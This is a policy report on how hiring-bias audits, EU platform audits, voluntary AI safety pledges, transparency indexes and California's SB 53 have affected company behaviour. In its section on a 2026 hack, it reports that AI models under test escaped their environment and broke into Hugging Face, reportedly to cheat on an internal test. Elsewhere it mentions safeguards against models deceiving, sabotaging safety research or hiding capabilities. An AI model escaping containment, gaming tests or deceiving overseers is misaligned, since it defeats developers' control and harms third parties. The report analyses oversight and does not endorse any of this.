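Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in the auditing business for *Auditing Work*, a companion to the Cornell study, and the interviews support the suspicion that employers hide bad results. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. In the audits the Cornell students found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Employers may be posting mainly their good results, but auditors may also overestimate how many tools fail because they sell audits.

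Getting the data was another problem, because the employer hires the auditor but a software vendor usually built the tool and controls much of the information about it. The law puts no duties on the vendor. Auditors also worried that the rules let dishonest employers pick favourable data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an employer may leave certain periods out of the audit as long as it discloses this, and that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

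Groves and colleagues trace some of the law's gaps to lobbying. In public comments on the draft rules, employers, auditors and civil rights groups disagreed about which tools to cover, and industry pressure helped shape the final definition. That definition is so narrow that an employer can avoid the audit by changing how much weight its recruiters officially give the software.

### Half of the audits contain a low ratio

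Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits.

That figure is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the Cornell study, though it sounds much worse. The Cornell figure counts individual ratios, and a typical report in that study had about 30 of them. If each ratio has a 2.3 percent chance of being low, a report with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also reflect chance in small groups more than bias in the tool.

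Missing information could hide many more ratios below 0.8. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. For example, a tool might advance 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also assess 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, it advanced 27 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. On worst-case assumptions like these, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers instead spread the missing people across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. A ratio of 0.9 therefore proves little when many applicants don't give their race or sex, though neither percentage measures how many tools discriminate.

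About one in six reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too few records. In one case the auditor had a computer generate applicants' scores at random. Such an audit costs money and meets the deadline, but its result is unrelated to how the tool treats people.

Even when an audit uses real data, the ratio on a company's website may be based on few of its own applicants, because the rules let several employers share an audit of the same product and pool their applicants' data. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like identical results in audits posted by the airline JetBlue and the drug company Pfizer, among others. Pooling is cheaper than separate audits and gives the auditor more data. But a company that sets an unusually high cut-off score can't learn from the pooled result whether its own hiring is biased.

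Repeat audits could show whether tools improve, but the researchers could find 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one. Without version numbers, readers also can't tell whether a better ratio reflects a repaired tool or different applicants.

Software has started to do some of this work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the required tests. They list the law's metrics and the reliability of the data among the remaining problems. Automation should make audits cheaper, which helps if employers spend the savings on fixing their tools, but it would also make it cheaper to comply without learning anything from the audit.

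### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

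All 32 companies had already published an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had learned of them from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in the collection by Gerchick and colleagues, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business.

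The department received very few complaints, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes, and never established whether its system was capturing them. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

In June 2025 the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised an "education-first approach". The department made little use of the city's technology office, which could have provided expertise.

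The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it would not research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or commit to investigating all the possible violations the comptroller found. It said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this offers little reassurance because it had not been looking for any. For an employer that posts nothing, the chance of a fine, and so the expected penalty, remains close to zero.

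Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt report the comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement. Either way, the department needs no special power to read employers' websites.

### A stronger agency with the same law

Enforcement may become stricter under the current city government. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money, more staff and a research division for complex investigations. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October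 2026). WilmerHale now advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools, an inexpensive first step that many had apparently not taken.

These changes affect the chance that somebody checks, but employers still have discretion over whether their tools are covered. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation still described the same duties to audit, publish and notify.

Other legislators have borrowed from New York's law without copying its main requirement, the bias audit. Connecticut's new rules on hiring software, which take effect in October 2027, require only notices, but they let courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when someone sues for discrimination. This gives companies a legal reason to test, whereas New York's law can put an honest company at a disadvantage by making it publish evidence against itself. Illinois made it a civil rights violation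 from January 2026 to use AI in hiring if the effect is discriminatory, so employers there have to worry about the impact ratio itself and not just about whether they have posted one.

### Platforms must answer their auditors

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify and publishes their names, so anyone could tell that a missing audit of TikTok was a violation. Among other duties, these services must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and let users choose recommendations that aren't based on a profile of them.

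Each platform pays for a yearly audit of whether it complied with the Act's duties. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance". In accounting, this means a high degree of confidence, but not certainty. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes draft rules that required auditors to consider three risks: that a platform breaks a duty, that its own controls fail to catch the breach, and that the auditor misses it too.

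The auditor then gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the audit report must include recommendations for specific measures and a timeframe for them, according to the text of the Act in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform has one month to adopt an implementation report setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the decision and describe any other measures it has taken to fix the problem. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

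If an auditor finds that an app switches personalised recommendations back on whenever the user closes it, and recommends a repair within three months, the head of engineering has a defined task and a deadline, and can ask for two engineers to do it. A finance chief who refuses will have to help explain the refusal in a document that the Commission, journalists and next year's auditor can read. By contrast, at a New York employer with an impact ratio of 0.67, the head of recruitment posts the number and has no further duty under the law, so anyone who wants money to repair the tool has to justify it on other grounds.

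The Act goes further than the Illinois law for frontier developers, which lets auditors suggest improvements but doesn't require the developer to respond. Compliance can still be symbolic, because a platform may find it cheaper to justify not fixing a problem than to fix it.

### The first round of platform audits

Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The study treats the four audit reports it covers as the full set published for major social media platforms in the first round. But *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites audits of YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest, so findings from the four reports may not hold for those platforms.

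The Act's rules on auditor independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit's subject in the year before the audit, must promise not to do so in the year after, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The platform has to change auditors after ten years in a row. However, the platform still hires and pays the auditor. EY also audits the financial accounts of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a firm in that position could lose more than one contract by upsetting its client. Neither New York nor the EU has tried Gujarat's system of assigning auditors by lottery.

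The opinions are an ambiguous measure of success, like any count of audit findings. The implementation reports are more useful because a researcher can see the finding behind each recommendation, what the platform promised to do about it, and whether the next auditor judged that the platform had kept its promise.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. It imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over misleading verification badges, its database of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The audits had little to do with this fine, because the Commission had opened its own investigation in 2023 and published preliminary findings on the same three subjects in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out. But the fine makes the audits more credible, because a platform that ignores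 a recommendation now knows that the Commission is prepared to punish violations.

### Where the two designs differ

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The Commission, from the number of users |
| What the auditor examines | Differences in results by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with the Act's duties |
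| Standard for passing | None | Three possible opinions |
| Duty after a bad result | Publish it | Carry out the recommendations, or justify refusing and describe any alternative |
| Who looks for violations | A city department, mainly after complaints | The Commission, on its own initiative |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation, counted daily | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The European design is easier to run because it covers a few dozen services, all of which the Commission can identify, while New York has many thousands of employers. A city could get a similar advantage by regulating vendors, since far fewer companies sell hiring software than use it. But Wright and colleagues point out that New York lacks power over vendors based elsewhere. They suggest instead that the law should cover any tool that produces a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the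 result, which would give employers much less say over whether their tools are covered. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to send every audit to a public archive in a standard format and to keep old audits available.

Nobody knows how much either law has added to safety spending. Neither the summaries published under New York's law nor the audit reports required by the Digital Services Act have to state what the audit cost.

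The effect on harm is just as uncertain. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to observe. If employers stop using hiring software, biased software will reject fewer people, but human recruiters may be more or less biased than the software. For platforms, a researcher would have to show that users saw less illegal or dangerous material because of an audit rather than the Act's other duties or a change in what people posted.

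New York's law would be the easier of the two to test, because vendors sell the same products to employers in other cities. A researcher could compare how each product treated women and ethnic minorities in New York and elsewhere, before and after July 2023. If gaps in treatment narrowed only in New York, the law would be a likely cause. If they narrowed everywhere, vendors might have fixed their products for all customers because of the law or for another reason, and the researcher would need to ask them what they changed and when. Vendors have much of the necessary data, but Local Law 144 doesn't require them to share it.

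## How frontier AI developers responded to pledges and disclosure laws

Frontier AI developers are few and journalists follow every release, so they can't avoid scrutiny as easily as an employer in New York, who can quietly decide that the bias-audit law doesn't cover its software. Since 2023, developers have made voluntary safety pledges to governments, and university researchers have ranked them publicly. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks.

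### Sixteen companies and eight promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked it in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

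Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff reach its model weights. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the others with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes work out at 17.)

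A zero for weight security doesn't mean that a company left its weights unprotected. It may have withheld details to avoid helping thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. But for each question about weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so complete silence wasn't necessary. Secrecy is even harder to justify for the next-lowest score, 34 percent for encouraging outsiders to report faults, because the companies had promised to offer rewards for such reports, and outsiders need to know about a reward to be encouraged by it.

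One criterion, whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, comes close to measuring safety spending. To earn the point, a company had to identify the team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, did so. By contrast, all 16 companies published what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway.

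The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Two extra months are unlikely to explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises more closely. If so, the scores mostly reflect which companies were already doing the work when they signed. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after any future pledge, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

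At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centred on safety frameworks. This is a better promise than "empowering" a team because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But some developers had frameworks before the summit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a paper from that April, already discussed how developers might update their frameworks. Counting frameworks after Seoul would therefore overstate the summit's effect.

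### Why transparency scores rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model used to build other products. When the index began in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its creators, hoped the ranking would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

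| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Where the information came from | Researchers' searches | Companies' own reports | Reports from seven companies, searches for six |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |

Changes in method explain much of the rise and fall in the averages, so they are weak evidence that public ranking worked for a year and then stopped working.

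In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounts for most of the 21-point rise. Transparency did improve, probably because of the index, but the disclosures may not have cost the companies much. Several earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create their training data.

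The fall in 2025 has several causes. Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. The paper's group averages imply that the nine previously scored companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly 8 points of the 17-point fall. The researchers also made the test harder by adding questions about how companies acquire data and how people use the models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) states that they also set a higher standard for several other questions.

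Scores for individual companies are more informative because every company faced the same new questions.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

A stricter test could easily lower a company's score by five points without any change in what it disclosed. That explanation is less convincing for Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, because their rivals lost much less. Mistral sent in no report, so the researchers had to search for its information. This may explain part of its fall, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But Anthropic also sent no report and lost only five points, while Meta sent one and lost nearly half its score.

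The clearest evidence of backsliding comes from the Israeli developer AI21 Labs. In 2024 it published how much computing and energy its training had used and how much carbon it had emitted. In 2025 it didn't publish these figures, which a change in scoring can't explain.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can stop a well-known company from becoming much more secretive than its rivals, but it won't prevent all of them from becoming more secretive together. The fear of a low score doesn't motivate every company, since Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored only 14.

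A high score also doesn't mean that a company spends much on safety. The index covers risk tests, safeguards and protection against theft, but a company can also earn points by publishing how much water its training used or the name of its web crawler. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, but in the study of the White House pledges it had scored 53 percent overall and zero on weight security.

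### Too early to judge Europe's code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for such models apply to developers whether or not they sign it. In the 2025 index, companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't.

This is weak evidence that the code made companies more open. Developers that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign. The researchers also finished scoring before October 2025, about two months after the Act's duties began and most of a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Most of the difference came from information about how people use a model, such as usage policies, from which an outsider can learn little about how carefully the developer tested it.

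The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only four months ago. Under the Digital Services Act, it took about two years to fine X after opening an investigation. A lack of fines under the AI Act by December 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of whether developers are complying or whether the Commission intends to punish those that don't.

### What developers sent to California

Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into ones that the state can monitor and enforce. So the developers that had made the most commitments had already done much of the work when the law took effect.

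Anthropic, for example, published a Frontier Compliance Framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. In the announcement, Anthropic describes such a framework as one of SB 53's key requirements, so it clearly published the document because of the law. It is much less clear whether complying changed anything inside the company, because Anthropic already had a voluntary safety framework and had endorsed the bill.

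Developers had also been reporting on individual models. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already published some of the safety information that their paper called for. Crediting all such reports in 2026 to California's law would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

SB 53 did start at least one new flow of information. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. A summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This matters because a company's staff often use a powerful model for months before the public can. But the clause applies to "any assessment", so it doesn't by itself require a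 developer to carry one out.

Outsiders can't tell how good these summaries are, because the law exempts them and reports of safety incidents from public records requests (statute text from Counsel Stack). There are good reasons to keep descriptions of a model's most dangerous abilities from criminals, but the secrecy means that only officials can judge whether the most original part of SB 53 led to better tests. Any hiring it caused is also hard to measure, since developers don't have to report how many people work on safety.

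California also has yet to decide how much detail a framework needs. Singer and colleagues, writing in November 2026 to guide the state, list this among its undecided questions, along with which companies to cover and how to sort through incident reports. Until the state decides, a developer has little reason to write more than its rivals. Few people understand these questions, and they often change employers. Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

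### The first alleged violation

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing such a model without these safeguards. That would violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI disputes the accusation, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

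OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

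Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because one of the company's earlier, weaker models already led the world in tests of completing tasks independently. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

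The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. If a company can decide what its promise means on the day of a release, the promise won't delay the release. OpenAI may still be right that the safeguards were unnecessary for this model. A court could determine what the framework said much more easily than how autonomous the model was.

OpenAI did spend on other safety measures. According to Fortune (2026), it described the model's protections against cyber misuse as its most comprehensive so far, and it offered developers $10 million of free access to its models for work on cyber defence. Providing that access costs OpenAI less than the $10 million retail price, but probably still more than the $1 million maximum fine for a violation. This spending was meant to stop people from misusing the model, whereas the promised safeguards that were missing concerned a model misbehaving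 by itself.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No investigation or fine has become public since, which leaves other developers unsure whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading of the law, is still examining it, or never examined it.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this kind of difficulty. It points out that the law includes no systematic check on compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The Midas Project could build its case from public documents, but exposing a violation that leaves no public trace would require an employee to come forward. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,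 reports that late amendments reduced the number of employees the law protects.

OpenAI, the company with the highest score, was also the first to be accused of violating SB 53, which is a little awkward for pledge studies. This doesn't make OpenAI the least careful developer. It had published a specific promise and an honest risk rating, which critics could compare. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

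### A hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

California said that the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, several categories of incident count only if they result in harm, and nobody was hurt. The public learned about the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

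A lower threshold would have helped only once OpenAI had noticed the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models had been breaking out for months before they reached Hugging Face. A company can't report what its monitoring misses, so unless monitoring is also required, a reporting requirement gives the least information about the companies that monitor least carefully.

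In August OpenAI asked California to require such monitoring while developers are training or testing a model, and to strengthen the law's cybersecurity requirements. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow, covering only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits this definition well, but a model copying its own weights to a rented server apparently would not, since no other organisation's confidential information would be at risk.

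The hack appears to have made OpenAI spend more on safety. OpenAI said that strengthening the security of its training and tests had taken "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute", and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also paused some internal work on a coming model, Astra, after deciding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company gave no figures, but the staff time, computing and delay it described are the main parts of a safety budget.

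OpenAI had a motive to emphasise these costs, because it had already begun paying them and a law that made its rivals pay too would cost it relatively little. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in controlling AI systems, told Fortune that the changes could protect OpenAI from newer competitors if the rules eventually covered more companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary. The burden on start-ups should be small as long as most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

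California's government reacted within two months of the hack. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill that he had vetoed in 2024, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

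- minimum safety standards that the state would set, instead of each company setting its own
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of incidents
- state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
- state power to limit AI that designs its own successors

The first two are still only recommendations, but they would address the problem that the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute exposed, because a developer would no longer be the only one to write and interpret its safety rules. California did use new evidence to propose stricter rules, but the most important evidence came from disclosures that SB 53 hadn't required, which complicates the view of SB 53 as a way for the state to gather evidence for later laws.

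### What the law started, preserved or recorded

A disclosure law can lead a developer to adopt a new practice, keep one it would otherwise have dropped, or merely document what it already does. The table shows SB 53's most likely contribution to each main development.

| What developers did | What existed before the law | Likely contribution of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Several voluntary frameworks by 2024 | Produced new documents and made promises enforceable |
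| Published safety reports with new models | Reports from leading developers by 2024 | Mostly recorded existing practice, but made it harder to stop |
| Sent the state summaries of risk from internal use | No equivalent duty in California | Started the reporting; effect on testing unknown |
| Disclosed the July breakouts | Voluntary disclosure | None directly, because the incidents fell below the threshold |
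| Paused some work on Astra (OpenAI) | A company framework with risk thresholds | Possibly made the framework harder to ignore, but the hack is a likelier cause |

A before-and-after study can miss the effect of a law that preserves existing disclosure. If Anthropic publishes the same kind of safety report in 2027 as it did in 2024, the study will find no change, even if the company would have published less without the law. Voluntary disclosure can shrink quickly. Meta's score on the transparency index fell by half in a year when no American law required it to keep publishing. Since January 2026, a large developer that stops publishing its framework risks a fine and, probably worse, a public accusation from a group like the Midas Project.

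The next editions of the index could help to measure this. Some of its questions are about topics that SB 53 covers, such as risk thresholds and tests before release, while others are about topics it doesn't, such as water use. If companies keep answering the first kind and stop answering the second, the law is probably why they still disclose. To make this comparison, researchers would have to keep the questions unchanged for a few years and exclude those that European law also affects.

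SB 53, California's law, does less to preserve the promises in a developer's safety framework. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the July hack, according to Constantin. The new version may well be stricter, but the law would also let a developer replace a demanding promise with an easier one, as long as it did so openly and before breaking the old one.

Kolt and colleagues expected reporting to give less cautious developers a reason to invest more in safety, because outsiders could check their claims. Most public information about the first year of SB 53 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores for keeping their White House pledges. A developer such as xAI would be a better test of that prediction, because it had one of the lowest transparency scores before the law took effect.

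### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic took its largest recent safety measure without being legally required to. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). He also said that no incident had prompted the decision.

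Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Such a delay could cost far more than any fine in the American frontier laws. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would have raised sales by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $785 million in revenue. The loss could be much smaller, because the company may make up some of the lost time and its smaller-scale research would continue during the delay.

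In a response published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is much shorter than the delay, since Anthropic's other research goes on and its rivals don't have to stop training.

The delay could also make the new model safer when it arrives. For example, Anthropic's engineers could use the six weeks to close a gap through which someone could have stolen the model, though this would hardly change the forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what the engineers fix before January.

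The estimate also helps to explain why Amodei wants legislation. A company that waits alone bears the full commercial loss and lets its rivals catch up or pull ahead, like the safe firm facing an unsafe competitor in the two-firm game. The waiting period in his proposed law would apply to every frontier developer, so each would lose less business to the others. The postponement would also probably be much longer than a few days.

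## What companies changed after particular outside audits

Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than a month after outside evaluators published a critical assessment of the company, but the timing alone doesn't show that the assessment caused the delay. An audit is more likely to have caused a change if it revealed a problem the company didn't know about or wasn't fixing, and if the change addresses that problem.

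### Three named companies and two that escaped at first

The best-known before-and-after comparison in AI auditing involves software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The companies had not commissioned this academic research, and the researchers needed no special access because anyone could buy the services.

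The researchers collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3 percent of the faces overall, but 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

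| Company | Original audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the original audit released new versions within seven months. Microsoft's mistakes on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test fell from about 56 to 4. The largest improvements were for the group that the audit had highlighted, as one would expect if the companies were responding to it.

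Amazon could have read the same paper and tested its own product the same way. It had plenty of money and engineers, yet its software still failed on almost a third of darker-skinned women. Being named in the paper seems to have mattered more than having the information. By contrast, publicity about workplace-safety fines also changed the behaviour of employers who had not been named.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first audit. Amazon's error rate of 31 percent in the second audit could have been down from, say, 45 percent, or it could have been unchanged. Raji and Buolamwini also had only these two companies to compare against, and IBM's second result was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's.

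IBM's case also shows why someone outside the company should repeat the test. In response to the first audit, IBM tested a new version on a similar set of faces and reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0 percent. The two tests used different images and settings, so IBM's figure wasn't necessarily dishonest, but a customer who relied on it would have expected far fewer mistakes.

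Neither audit measured what the repairs cost or whether they reduced harm. A company can improve its results on well-lit official portraits without improving them as much on blurred security camera images. More accurate software may also sell better to police forces, and some critics objected to police use regardless of accuracy.

### Amazon's objections and HireVue's press release

Amazon rejected the second audit. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud-computing business, replied in January 2019 that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had confused its facial analysis product, which can guess someone's sex from a photograph, with its facial recognition product, which police use to match a photograph to a person. Wood added that Amazon's own tests of the newer version had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

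The distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition is correct, and an error rate for one can't be applied to the other. But Amazon was selling facial analysis too, so the audit had found a fault in a real product. Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition in June 2020, almost a year and a half after the audit was published, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. The audit had given campaigners evidence, but the protests are a more likely reason for the timing.

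A company can also use a favourable audit as advertising. HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine an assessment for people early in their careers. In January 2021 HireVue announced that ORCAA had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at Brookings who had read the audit, objected in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it covered one narrow use. The audit did not cover the facial analysis that critics had attacked HireVue for.

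HireVue announced at the same time that it had dropped facial analysis. It said its analysis of applicants' language had improved so much that analysing their faces added little. If so, the audit didn't cause the company's most important change. A privacy group's 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission may have had more influence, although HireVue didn't cite it as the reason.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

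METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports this year. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey with too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, including the results of its own tests.

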